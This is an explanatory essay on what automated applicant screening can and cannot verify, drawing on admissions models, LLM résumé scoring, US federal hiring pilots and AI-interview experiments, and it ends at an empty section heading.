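# What automated applicant screening cannot verify, and the case for human reviewers

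## What a screening system can and cannot check

Automated applicant screening is the use of software to score, rank or filter applications before or during human review. Employers, universities and fellowship programmes use it, usually because they receive so many applications. The Common Application, the main portal for applying to US colleges, received over 6.6 million first-year applications in 2021–22, about a fifth more than two years earlier (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, 2023). An admissions office with a few months and a fixed staff cannot spend long on each application it receives. A screening system gives the office an order in which to read applications, or a list of applicants to reject.

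An application consists largely of claims that may be true or false, such as "I led the project". How much people should review the software's scores depends on what the software can find out about these claims, which depends on how it scores applications.

### Two ways of turning a file into a score

One common form of screening system is a model trained on past decisions. The developers collect old applications and their outcomes, turn each application into a row of numbers, and fit a function that predicts the outcome from the row. Lee and colleagues did this with 13,248 applications to a selective US university, turning each into a row with 1,434 columns. Of these, 888 were yes-or-no entries for categories such as intended major, 171 were numerical, and 375 recorded the words that applicants used to describe their activities and honours. They used gradient boosting, which adds up the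 predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. The model outputs a probability that the university would admit the applicant.

So the number estimates how a past committee would have decided, not how well the applicant would do as a student or whether the application is truthful. The model predicted admissions better than the university's old method, which sorted applicants by SAT score. Among the 2,650 applicants set aside for testing, the old method's top group of 1,509 contained 82.5% of those the university eventually admitted. A group of the same size picked by the model contained 91.9%.

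The other form needs no archive of decisions, because staff write a rubric and a language model applies it to each application. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes such a system at Purdue University's summer research programme, which received about 3,000 applications for 2026. Fixed criteria, including a minimum grade average of 3.2, reduced these to about 1,200. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored each applicant's statement of purpose from 0 to 3 under six headings. The rubric ties each score to something a reader can find in the statement. Under "initiative", for instance, one point requires at least one activity beyond compulsory coursework, and three require that the applicant looked for opportunities outside the home institution.

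In the prompt, staff gave the model the whole rubric and the statement, and asked for a score and a rationale under each heading, supported by excerpts from the statement. They had scored a few statements at each level themselves, and adjusted the prompt until the model's scores matched theirs. A coordinator then read the results alongside the statements and drew up the shortlist. The prototype in United Nations University's *AI-Assisted CV Screening* is similar. It extracts the requirements from a job posting, assesses each CV against them, and leaves the hiring decision to people.

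Purdue's excerpt requirement is a safeguard. Aggarwal and colleagues call it their most valuable design choice for human review, because the coordinator could quickly confirm that a score rested on something the applicant had written. But an applicant who invented a laboratory at another university can write the same sentence as one who sought out a real one, and both will get the three points.

### Plausibility and verification

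A claim is plausible when it fits the rest of the application. Verifying it means checking it against evidence the applicant does not control, such as a record, a test or a referee. "I led the project" becomes more plausible beside a senior job title, dates that line up and a detailed account of what went wrong in the second month. These details are some evidence, since people who led projects can usually supply them, but the applicant wrote them all, and a false claim can come with details just as good.

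Different claims need different evidence. A degree can be verified against the awarding university's records, and software with access to those records can do this as well as a clerk can.

An interviewer, human or automated, can check a programming skill by setting a task that requires it. In the hiring experiment that *Better Together* (2025) reports, software engineers listed an average of 23 skills each, and the job required advanced proficiency in three: React, JavaScript and CSS, which are tools for building web pages. An applicant can list all three on a résumé without being able to demonstrate any of them. The study cites earlier research in which applicants deliberately inflated their skills in more than half of applications, and people also overrate themselves in good faith.

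Credit for joint work is harder to check. No register records who had the idea, who did most of the analysis and who contributed little beyond attending meetings. A test shows what the applicant can do today, which is weak evidence about who did what two years ago. Only people who were there can say, and they may remember it differently or want to be kind.

Some claims need more than one kind of evidence. A transcript verifies that a school gave a certain grade, but what the grade shows about the student also depends on how that school marks, since grading scales and habits differ between schools. Interpreting this local meaning of a credential requires knowledge of the school or data about it. Lee and colleagues removed the names of high schools from their data to protect applicants' identities, and they had no access to transcripts or school reports, so their model received each grade average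 without the name of the school that gave it.

*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), a theoretical economics study of hiring, makes a similar distinction between what employers observe, such as credentials and work history, and the productive qualities they have to infer. Applicants supply reports about those qualities, and some are better than others at producing a favourable report, regardless of how well they would do the job.

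### Limits of skill and limits of information

A screening system can misjudge a résumé because of how it is presented. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five ways: as bullet points, with padding, as paragraphs, with AI polish, and with the jumbled layout that file conversion can produce. An automatic check removed any version that altered the facts. Six small open language models scored every résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs. Depending on the model, 28.5% to 45.6% of the pairwise decisions changed when only the presentation had changed. Some of these changes corrected an earlier mistake, but a system this sensitive to presentation is unreliable even at judging the evidence it has.

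Better models can fix this. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, picked the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs, and larger and newer models generally did better than small, old ones. However, the test measures only how well models read résumés. The candidates were invented, so there were no facts about them beyond the résumé, and even a score of 100% would not show whether real applicants describe themselves truthfully.

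A screening system cannot verify a claim if the applicant's file lacks the information needed to check it, however accurately the system reads the file. Suppose a hundred applicants write "led the project". Sixty of them led, forty assisted, and their files are otherwise alike. The best possible model would give each applicant a 60% chance of having led.

The system must give the same prediction for the same input, so it gives one number, p, to all hundred applicants. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, shows that the best forecast for people with identical data is the rate in their group. The Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts, is the squared gap between the forecast and what was true, counting 1 for a leader and 0 for an assistant. With 60 leaders and 40 assistants, the average penalty is 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p², which is smallest at p = 0.6,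 where it is 0.24. A larger model, or more training data of the same kind, cannot lower this minimum.

Each applicant either led or did not, so the 60% figure describes only the group. Lee and colleagues likewise warn that in one of their own pools with a 90% admission rate, nine applicants in ten might have been certain of a place while the tenth had no chance. Their model gave admitted applicants probabilities across the whole range from low to high. They attribute this largely to the model's lack of letters, essays and transcripts, and they advise showing staff only the pools, never a probability for one person.

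Now suppose the programme asks referees who were there, and they confirm 90% of the true leaders but also, out of kindness or poor memory, 20% of the assistants.

| Referee's answer | Led | Assisted | Total | Chance of having led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms | 54 | 8 | 62 | 87% |
| Does not confirm | 6 | 32 | 38 | 16% |
| All applicants | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |

The average penalty falls by half, from 0.24 to 0.12. If the programme has fifty places and wants leaders, a blind choice gets it thirty leaders on average, and a choice among the confirmed applicants gets it 43 or 44. But six leaders had referees who did not back them. If the programme drops everyone unconfirmed, those six are wrongful rejections, people screened out who should have advanced.

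Software can do this weighing if someone enters the referee's answer in the file. A human reviewer who reads the same hundred files, and knows nothing else about the applicants or their projects, can't get above 60% either, because the improvement comes entirely from the new evidence.

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) found something close to this in medical data. They studied emergency patients with bleeding in the gut, for whom hospitals use a risk score with nine inputs, and sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups whose members had identical inputs. No formula using only those inputs could have told patients in the same group apart, yet doctors' decisions about whom to admit to hospital still carried information about who would go on to suffer harm. Most of the groups were tiny, and the researchers call this part of their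 evidence suggestive. The doctors could also examine the patients, an advantage that a reader of applications often lacks.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) shows that an expert can be clearly less accurate than an algorithm overall and still have information that no algorithm could get from its own inputs. Comparing the accuracy of the person and the machine is therefore the wrong way to look for this kind of knowledge. An expert who has it may be a good addition to the algorithm despite being a bad replacement for it.

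### Meehl's broken leg

The best-known example of a person who knows more than the formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In Recht's retelling, a statistical table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg would be right to ignore the table and put the chance near zero. The table has no column for broken legs because they are rare, yet this one outweighs everything the table includes. An admissions reader might learn a similarly decisive fact, such as that a laboratory closed the year before an applicant claims to have run a project there. The referee's answer in the worked example is weaker and more ordinary evidence, because it could be wrong and only shifts the odds.

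Meehl's book mostly argues against overruling formulas whenever a case feels special. Meehl held that statistical rules do at least as well as expert judgment when there are few possible outcomes and both have the same data. Later research has largely agreed. Recht cites a 2000 review of 136 predictions in which mechanical methods were clearly better in 46%, the two were about level in 48%, and experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. When an expert insists that a case is different, Meehl suggested recording each such claim and seeing how often the expert turns out to be right.

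A reviewer can also misuse a true fact. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) points out that a broken-leg cue has to lie outside the model, because correcting for something the model already includes counts it twice. If the model has already given credit for a heavy course load, a reviewer who raises the score to reward it makes the score worse. To avoid this, the reviewer has to know what went into the score.

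### The argument for human review

People often call the remedy a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews the system's output and has the power to change the result. The argument for it has five premises, and each case below tests at least one of them.

1. The score depends on the file. Two applicants with the same file get the same score, apart from random variation between runs, whatever the truth about them.
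2. Facts that matter to the decision lie outside the file. If everything relevant is already in it, the remaining errors are errors of reading, and better software may be the cheaper cure.
3. Reviewers can obtain those facts. They may know the school, telephone a referee or question the applicant. A reviewer who has only the file and the score may still catch a misreading, but cannot verify a claim that way.
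4. Reviewers use the facts well when they change a score. They have to recognise which facts are decisive, give the weaker ones no more than their due, and leave the score alone when they have learned nothing new.
5. The gain is worth the time. In the worked example, a hundred enquiries to referees bring in 13 or 14 more leaders for fifty places. At Purdue the coordinator's whole review took about four hours, which comes to twelve seconds for each of the 1,200 applicants if spread evenly. That is time to glance at an excerpt, and far too little to call anyone.

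## Self-rated expertise in US federal hiring

From 2010 until very recently, most applicants for US federal jobs rated their own expertise. They filled in a questionnaire about the job's tasks, choosing an answer on a scale for each one. *Trust, but Verify* (Kupor, 2026) gives the example of software development, where the scale ran from "I have no experience" to "I am an expert". Software turned the answers into a score, and agencies ranked applicants by it. Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, which is now trying to end the practice.

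Before 2010, applicants wrote long essays about their knowledge, skills and abilities. According to FedSmith (2019), some people thought the essays deterred casual applicants, while others thought they deterred the best ones. The Obama administration dropped the essays, and agencies turned to self-rating questionnaires. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) already had a self-rating schedule for some professional and administrative jobs. In 2000, the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which protects merit hiring in the civil service, had called that schedule adequate "only for the short term." OPM withdrew it in February 2026, as Kupor (2026) announced in *Ending Use of Administrative Careers with America Assessments*.

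Madison and Menchaca (2025), in *Beyond the checkbox*, explain why questionnaires lasted so long. In the 1950s over half of federal workers were clerks, whose skills are fairly easy to test. The white-collar workforce now has more than 400 occupations, and anecdotal accounts suggest that developing a test for one of them can take 18 months and cost $250,000. Agencies receive more than 22 million applications a year for at most 300,000 jobs. A questionnaire costs them almost nothing, needs no one to mark it and is rarely challenged in court.

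### Automated scoring without machine learning

Staff decide in advance how many points each answer is worth, and the software adds them up without using a learned model. Suppose a questionnaire lists ten tasks and gives up to five points for each. A good engineer who answers cautiously and picks four every time gets 40, while a beginner who ticks "expert" ten times gets 50. A more advanced program would calculate the same totals. If the tasks are the right ones, the ranking is wrong entirely because of what the applicants said about themselves. The questionnaire is an unusually clear case of exaggeration because the software has not also misread a résumé or copied the preferences of a past committee.

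In the next step, an HR specialist compared the résumés with the job's minimum qualifications, usually without guidance from the hiring manager and often without knowing the work. Madison and Menchaca write that applicants learned, in response, to copy keywords from the announcement into their résumés and rate themselves expert in everything. Skilled people who did not know to do this were often wrongly rejected at the first step.

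Some applicants overrate themselves without lying. MSPB's *Evaluating Job Applicants* (2014) distinguishes dishonest applicants from honest ones who cannot recall the right experience or don't know how much more skilled others can be. OPM's *Occupational Questionnaires*, a page of advice to agencies, acknowledges that inflated scores are a concern and suggests a warning in the job announcement as one remedy. A warning may make some applicants more careful, but it does not verify their ratings.

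Still, MSPB ranked questionnaires among the useful methods, ahead of résumés, grade averages and years of experience. Self-ratings can provide some information, since people who have never done a task may well admit it. They are much less useful for picking the best of several hundred applicants when many claim the top rating. MSPB also observed that unverified résumé claims become more useful when a reference check confirms or contradicts them.

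### Experts decide who is qualified

In January 2019, OPM and the US Digital Service, a federal technology team, began testing an alternative called Subject Matter Expert Qualification Assessments. Under the usual procedure, HR specialists decided who was qualified and sent the hiring manager a list, known as a certificate. Managers often hired nobody from it. In the new procedure, people who did the job, or managed those who did, decided who was qualified.

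The experts began with a two-day workshop with HR staff. They listed the tasks they regularly did, worked out which competencies these required and at what level, and wrote two sets of interview questions, one to test breadth of knowledge and the other depth. The job announcement then listed these competencies as the required qualifications.

Next the experts read résumés, but only the first two pages of work history at one agency and the first three at the other. Federal résumés tend to be long, and the limit was meant to help applicants from private companies, who usually write short ones. The experts said afterwards that the limit had not hindered them. When two experts disagreed about a résumé, a third decided.

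Applicants who passed had a structured telephone interview with one expert, who asked the prepared questions, wrote down the answers as fully as possible and rated each against the required level. Those who passed had a second interview. The choice of method had research behind it: Government Executive's *Predicting Performance* (2005) gives structured interviews 26 for how well they predict success in a job, and the practice of awarding points for training and experience just 1. (These look like squared correlations, in per cent.)

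The experts had to record a reason for every rejection, naming the competency the applicant lacked. HR specialists checked that the reasons were complete and sent some back. They deferred to the experts on the substance, although the government's hiring software has an override function. HR waited until after the interviews to apply the legal preference for veterans, sort the qualified applicants into categories and issue the certificate.

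### The first two pilots

The U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019) covers pilots at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which wanted up to ten IT specialists, and the Department of the Interior, which wanted up to seven system administrators. All the jobs were GS-13, a fairly senior grade on the federal pay scale. The agency's companion volume, *SME-QA Hiring Pilot* (2019), gives the count at each stage.

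| Stage | HHS | Interior |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 164 | 224 |
| Passed the experts' résumé review | 103 | 78 |
| Passed the first interview | 54 | 38 |
| Passed the second interview and qualified | 36 | 25 |
| Selected | 7 | 13 |

In five earlier HHS hiring rounds for similar jobs, HR specialists found an average of 51% of applicants qualified, and managers selected an average of three people. In the pilot, the experts found 22% qualified and managers selected seven. Interior's change was larger, from 95% qualified and nobody selected before the pilot to 11% qualified and 13 people selected in it, but its baseline is a single hiring round, which could have gone badly for many reasons. Both agencies also joined the pilots because they had received certificates with no qualified candidates, so some improvement was likely anyway.

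The middle rows of the table are more relevant to verification. The experts passed 181 résumés, but only 61 of those applicants passed both interviews. The published counts do not separate withdrawals from failures, so some of the other 120 may have withdrawn. Even so, the experts, using criteria they had written themselves, passed many applicants who could not show the required knowledge when asked. For this reason, the US Digital Service warned agencies against relying on résumé review alone.

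The interviews tested what applicants knew at the time, not which roles they had held, though an applicant who cannot explain how a server migration works has probably not led one.

The pilot team also tested whether HR specialists could review the résumés in the experts' place. It gave all 388 résumés to two specialists, who worked separately using the experts' own criteria. Their decisions differed from the experts' and differed widely from each other's, so written criteria were not enough to replace the experts' knowledge. The experts also disagreed among themselves. At HHS, 27% of résumé reviews needed a tie-break, and at Interior 20% did, after an extra hour of training and the removal of a "borderline" rating. Without a comparable figure for the HR specialists, it's hard to say how much more consistent the experts were.

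### What the later totals leave out

Agencies kept using the procedure. The U.S. Digital Service's *Results* page lists 17 completed hiring rounds, including the two pilots, with 6,450 applicants, 933 of them qualified, 406 selections and 274 accepted offers. About one applicant in seven qualified, and managers selected more than two in five of those.

These totals have no comparison group. The agencies that took part had several vacancies to fill and were willing to commit their experts, so they might have done better than average even with an ordinary questionnaire. Results also varied widely between rounds. In a joint round for data scientists, agencies selected 105 of the 107 people who qualified. The General Services Administration had 50 vacancies for contract specialists and 203 qualified applicants but selected only 30. The Environmental Protection Agency found just two qualified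 people among 102 applicants for an IT job and selected one. Whether a manager selects someone depends on budgets, timing and the other candidates as well as on the quality of the assessment.

The totals also do not include anyone's later performance in the job or what happened to the 5,517 applicants who did not qualify. They would be the same even if the experts had turned away good people.

A government dashboard published in January 2021 allowed a rough comparison of assessment methods. Nextgov's *Can better data improve federal hiring?* reported that 90% of competitive postings open to the public used a self-assessment followed by an HR review of résumés, and that 53% of these led to a selection. The figure was also 53% for postings that added one other type of assessment, such as a multiple-choice exam. It was 100% for the expert procedure, but that figure came from only a handful of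 pilots.

It was also 100% for postings that combined a questionnaire and another assessment with USA Hire, OPM's automated tests of general abilities. This supports using a test that no expert has to mark as much as the first 100% supports using expert judgment. Both results are weak evidence, since the agencies chose their own methods and the measure counts any selection, good or bad. But the comparison gives no reason to think that a human, rather than a test, has to do the checking.

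### The cost in expert time

Each pilot used eight experts for up to 50 hours each over two to three months. That is at most 400 hours per agency, or 57 hours per hire at HHS and 31 at Interior. The maximum per applicant is about two hours, compared with twelve seconds of a coordinator's time in Purdue's review. HR specialists spent an average of 118 more hours on each pilot. HHS also had HR staff sit in on every interview, which took 145 hours, while Interior's staff read the transcripts instead.

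Spending 57 hours of experts' time may well be worthwhile when hiring a senior specialist. That is under 3% of a working year, and MSPB has put the cost of a bad hire at up to three times the person's salary. At that upper figure, the procedure would pay for the experts' time if it prevented about one bad hire in every hundred hires. But nobody has shown that it prevents any, and the experts have to put off their own work to take part.

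Interviewing applicants in two rounds saves expert time. The US Digital Service worked through a case with 67 first interviews and 38 second interviews, which take 105 expert hours at an hour each. Putting two experts in a single interview with each of the 67 applicants would take 134 hours. The team later raised its estimate to two hours per interview, to include preparation and writing up, but two rounds still take fewer hours.

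Volume is a harder problem, because more than 100 to 200 applications overwhelmed a group of eight to ten experts. Both pilots therefore closed their announcements at midnight on the day the hundredth application arrived, and both closed within two days. The US Digital Service admitted that this favours the fastest applicants and those with advance notice over the best qualified. A good engineer who looked at the jobs site on the third day was never assessed, and the table does not count such people as rejections.

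Spending two expert hours on each of 22 million applications would take about 21,000 people working full time. Madison and Menchaca conclude that the method suits some jobs but cannot scale to the whole government, and that managers with only one or two posts to fill rarely think it worth the time. Sharing helps because one set of experts can fill posts at several agencies. Better tools also help. Later rounds used a résumé review tool and let applicants schedule their own interviews, and two agencies replaced the first interview with a written assessment. They went from announcement to certificate in about five and a half weeks, compared with three and a half months in the HHS pilot. AI interviews could save more of the experts' time if they test skills as well as an expert does.

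### Policy since 2024

The *Chance to Compete Act of 2024* (2024) requires agencies to examine applicants for competitive posts with a "technical assessment" from 23 December 2027. This assessment must be specific to the position, let applicants demonstrate their skills, and not rely mainly on an automated self-assessment. The Act allows subject matter experts to develop and run such assessments with HR staff. An agency can exempt a type of job for three years if its head certifies that a technical assessment is impracticable.

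In its Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025, the Trump administration gave agencies until 30 September 2025 to stop rating and ranking applicants by self-assessment. In the fiscal year that ended that day, 91% of announcements open to the public relied on self-report questionnaires alone, according to OPM's *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Consolidated Report to Congress* (2025). Only 15% of 117 agencies had the specialist psychologists who usually develop tests. But OPM had trained 53 people to teach the expert procedure within their agencies.

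OPM's *Guidance on the Use of Self-Reported Assessments* (February 2026) still allows agencies to use questionnaires to decide, pass or fail, whether an applicant meets the minimum qualifications. Agencies may not use them to rank applicants, except in the lowest grades, in seasonal work or with a waiver. An exaggerated answer can therefore still get an applicant past the minimum-qualifications check, but it should no longer put that applicant at the top of the list.

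OPM has mostly turned to standard tests to rank applicants. In March 2026 it extended USA Hire from 138 job types to 412. A reasoning test is harder to inflate than a self-rating, but these tests measure general abilities such as reasoning and reading, and a high score doesn't show that someone can administer a server. Kupor nonetheless presents the expansion as the point when the government starts to "verify" skills. OPM also counts a structured résumé review as a technical assessment. In the 2019 pilots, that step let through 181 people, of whom 61 later qualified.

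According to OPM's *Chance to Compete Act of 2024* implementation plan (2026), 34.3% of job announcements open to the public included a technical or off-the-shelf assessment by early 2026. About two-thirds had neither, months after the September deadline, though exempt jobs may account for some of them. OPM aims to reach 100% of competitive posts by fiscal year 2028. By the end of November 2026, it had also begun reviewing how the government defines its jobs, and the review will eventually cover more than 600 job series, according to Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026).

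In an August memo, OPM encouraged agencies to use AI in hiring. *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (Robles, 2026) reports that OPM is also exploring new AI tools for the government's hiring software. The memo covers résumé screening, which OPM generally treats as lower-risk if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record (Edwards, 2026, *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring Process*). This review may catch a summary that misstates a résumé, but the official needs other evidence to catch a false résumé.

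OPM is still developing a measure of the quality of the people agencies hire. Until it has one, it can count how many announcements use the new assessments but cannot determine whether the assessments lead to better hires.

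## AI interviews that test the skills on a résumé

The federal pilots took up to two hours of expert time per applicant, partly because people had to conduct the interviews. Software can now conduct them, and the best evidence on how well it checks skills comes from two experiments at micro1, an online recruitment platform. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes both. An earlier version of the paper, *Better Together*, covered only one.

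micro1's software turns the employer's job description into a list of skills and a plan for the interview. The candidate then talks to it for 30 to 40 minutes. It asks an opening question about each skill and follow-ups that depend on the answers, and for technical jobs it also sets a short coding task. A language model rates each skill from the transcript and the code as Not Familiar, Junior, Mid-level or Senior. Recruiters receive the ratings, an overall score out of 100, a score for signs of cheating, and a link to the video and transcript, which they rarely open.

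Purdue's system could only score what applicants chose to write. An AI interview adds evidence because candidates have to answer questions they did not choose.

### Two experiments with a blind final interview

In the first experiment, micro1 advertised four engineering jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to the AI interview. The researchers randomly split the 1,108 who completed it into two halves. For one half, recruiters saw each candidate's résumé and a Resume Score, which measures how well the résumé's keywords match the job. For the other half, they also saw the interview report. Each recruiter drew up a shortlist, and a hiring manager interviewed everyone on the lists without knowing which group they came from. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the hiring manager's interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.

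The second experiment tested the whole procedure on 34,493 applicants for a junior job building web pages. This time, applicants were randomly split into two groups when they applied. One group went straight to recruiters, who again had résumés and Resume Scores. The other group was invited to the AI interview. Of these, 5,560 completed it and 286 met the platform's standard, which included a rating of at least Mid-level in React, JavaScript and CSS. Recruiters sent 35 finalists from each group to a hiring manager, who again did not know which group each came from. Nineteen of the AI-interview finalists passed, compared with twelve from the other group.

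Both results are imprecise. The first gap is 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so the 95% range runs from about 1 point to 34. The second is 20 points with a standard error of 11.8, so its range starts slightly below zero. If the interview made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. Weighting the two results by their precision gives about 18 points, with a range of 5 to 32. The interview probably helps recruiters choose, but the benefit could be small or large.

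Every candidate in the first experiment had completed the interview, so differences in willingness to take it cannot explain that gap. The information in the report is the most likely explanation. Recruiters who had the report chose candidates with weaker Resume Scores and stronger skill ratings. But each recruiter worked in only one condition, so a few unusually good recruiters in the report group could also have widened the gap.

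The AI report was most useful for junior candidates. Aka and colleagues took 4,372 past candidates who had been through both an AI interview and a human one, and trained models to predict who passed the human one. When one candidate in a pair had passed and the other had failed, a model with only the usual information ranked the one who had passed higher 62% of the time for junior roles. Adding the AI report raised this to 79%. For other roles, it raised the figure from 78% to 86%.

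All these results use a human interview as the benchmark. Someone who explains React well to software will probably explain it well to a manager too, but may not be good at the job. The study did not track performance after hiring.

Two of the four researchers also have ties to the product. Ali Ansari founded micro1 and was running it while studying part-time for a master's degree, according to The Stanford Daily's *micro1 founder Ali Ansari on AI and human intelligence* (2025). Nima Yazdani is also affiliated with the company, while the two lead authors list only Stanford. In *micro1 raises $35M to build the AI platform for human intelligence* (2025), published two months after the paper first appeared, Ansari announced an investment valuing the company at $500 million and listed AI interviews first among the parts of its business. The blind final interview is a good safeguard, since a manager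 who doesn't know which group a candidate is in can't favour either group. But micro1 keeps its prompts and scoring method secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

### Listed skills that candidates could not demonstrate

The interview tested only three skills, leaving about twenty others on an average résumé unverified. In the second experiment, 21.3% of the candidates who completed the interview received the lowest rating, Not Familiar, for at least one tested skill they had listed. In an audit of 720 earlier candidates on the platform, the figure was 21.6%. Across the two samples, 10% to 12% of candidates failed two or more skills, and 5% to 8% failed all three. That comes to about 0.4 failed skills per candidate, or 13% of the skills tested if everyone had listed all three.

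Aka and colleagues found that younger and less experienced candidates failed more often, as did those with weaker Resume Scores and those from poorer countries. Men and women differed little. The paper does not give separate rates for React, JavaScript and CSS.

The 21% is an undercount in one respect, because a candidate who listed React but turned out to be a beginner would be rated Junior, which was too low for the job but did not count as a failure.

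Surveys of job seekers produce much higher figures, but they measure something different. Henle, Dineen and Duffy (2017), in *Assessing Intentional Resume Deception*, asked 370 students and 262 working adults whether they had deliberately misrepresented themselves in a recent job search. Averaged over three samples, 72% admitted to embellishing their résumés at least to some extent, 61% to leaving out something relevant and 31% to making something up. Aka and colleagues cite this research for skill inflation in more than half of applications, but the survey counted people who admitted to any embellishment, whether of a skill, a job title or their part in a project. Most answers were near the bottom of a seven-point scale, so many of these people had probably exaggerated only slightly.

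Henle and colleagues also recount a test from the early 1990s. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey advertised for an electrician with experience of the Sontag connector, which does not exist. The agency received 170 résumés from people who claimed to know the device. Fifty-five said they were certified or licensed to use it, and some described projects they said they had completed with it. An interviewer who knew the trade would have caught them quickly. Software that took its list of skills from the advertisement might have asked about Sontag connectors and rated the answers.

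### Failed answers and false claims

A rating of Not Familiar means that the candidate showed no proficiency in that interview. An independent expert reviewed 60 randomly chosen recordings for any sign of proficiency and agreed with the AI on 96.1% of skills, or all but seven of 180 (three per interview). This is a good result, but less impressive than it sounds, because only about 13% of ratings are Not Familiar. A rater who never gave that rating would still agree with the expert roughly 87% of the time. If all seven disagreements were over the two dozen or so Not Familiar ratings, the expert would have rejected more than a quarter of those ratings.

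The expert judged the same recordings as the AI, which tests the marking but not whether the interview gave the candidate a fair chance. If someone froze, misheard the question or had a bad connection, both markers would find no proficiency. The higher failure rate in poorer countries could come from inflated résumés, but also from slower connections or accents that the software transcribes badly.

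As with the federal self-ratings, failing a fair test does not prove dishonesty. A programmer who used CSS every day five years ago may list it in good faith and then fumble the question. Henle and colleagues make the same point about checking résumés against records, which cannot distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, a memory lapse or bad advice from a placement service. The reason for the failure hardly matters for the job itself, because the employer needs someone who can write CSS now, but it does matter if the employer takes the failure as proof of lying and discounts the rest of the résumé.

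Some candidates who should fail will also pass. In the second experiment, recruiters manually reviewed the 286 successful candidates and removed those they thought had cheated, because those candidates had looked at other tabs or devices or kept their video off. So people still did part of the checking, and a candidate who hid outside help better could have got through.

### Applicants who decline the interview

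Three-quarters of the people micro1 invited never completed the interview. Aka and colleagues treat this dropout as a second mechanism, separate from verification, that changes who is left in the pool before anyone has tested their claims. Both mechanisms operated at once in the second experiment, and 70 finalists are too few to separate their effects.

More experienced people, women and people with lower Resume Scores were somewhat more likely to drop out, but these and the other recorded traits explain less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. The researchers think motivation explains more. Five months later they looked up a sample of the applicants on LinkedIn. People who had completed the interview were more likely to report a new job than those who hadn't, but passing it made hardly any difference: 16% of those who didn't complete it reported a new job, against 21% of those who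 completed it and failed and 23% of those who passed. Of the candidates recruiters then shortlisted, 41% had a new job, though for some it may have been the one they were interviewing for.

The 5,560 people who completed the interview spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. The researchers estimate that applicants spent about 45 hours for every hour recruiters saved.

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,296 US applicants for jobs in programming, web design and content creation to different next steps, to test how each step affected withdrawal. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Of the 94 invited to a live interview on Zoom, 68% took part. Of the 2,535 asked to record answers to the same kind of questions with no interviewer present, 40% did so.

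Strong applicants withdrew too. Among people whose CVs scored in the top tenth, 92% clicked the link, but only 44% of those asked to record answers did so. Men and women were equally likely to click, but women were about five percentage points less likely to finish a recording.

The AI itself seems to have put off few people. When the invitation said that AI would mark the answers, the completion rate was three percentage points lower than when it said that people would, and the difference could be due to chance. In a separate survey of 606 people with suitable skills, those who imagined a recorded interview thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, while those who imagined a live one thought it had invited 21%. The recorded group therefore expected more competition, and they also rated the process as less fair. Unlike a recorded interview, micro1's AI interviewer replies to the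 candidate, which might help, although its completion rate was lower still.

Applicants who withdraw from the interview have not failed it, and some have accurate résumés. An employer who requires the interview verifies more of the remaining applicants' claims, but has fewer applicants to choose from and loses some good candidates without learning which ones.

### Questions about past work

Unlike micro1, Avery and colleagues asked candidates to describe a past experience, such as setting hard goals for a project, and to explain what they did. A commercial AI tool scored the transcripts, except for 25 with answers too short to judge, and professional recruiters scored the recordings.

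A year later, the AI's scores predicted who had found a new job or role better than the recruiters' scores did. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7 percentage point higher chance of having found one, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' scores. When the researchers put both scores in the same model, the recruiters' scores added almost nothing. This is evidence against the idea that a person will learn more than software from the same answers. But even the AI's scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found new work.

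Neither the tool nor the recruiters could verify the stories. A candidate can claim a colleague's achievement as their own and may score well by describing it fluently. In the surveys by Henle and colleagues, people who fabricated more on their résumés also tended to invent more interview answers, with a correlation of 0.64 among students and 0.78 among working adults. An interview verifies a claimed skill when the answer demonstrates it, as a working piece of code does, but a story about past work is another unverified claim.

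The micro1 experiments therefore show that AI interviews, and not only people, can check whether an applicant has a skill now, provided that some questions and a short task can bring it out. The evidence comes from junior technical jobs, where Aka and colleagues expect the gains to be largest. A skill that takes months to show, such as keeping a large project on schedule, would need another kind of test.

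Automated screening still cannot verify who led a past project. Henle and colleagues give the level of someone's involvement in a project as an example of what employers may be unable to confirm and so have to accept. A technical interview helps a little. In the earlier example, a hundred applicants wrote "led the project", and sixty of them were telling the truth. If an interview about the work passes 95% of the leaders and 75% of the assistants, who used the same code and sat in the same meetings, then 57 leaders and 30 assistants pass. Passing therefore raises the chance that an applicant led the project from 60% to 66%, while a referee's confirmation raised it to 87%.

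## Applications written with AI

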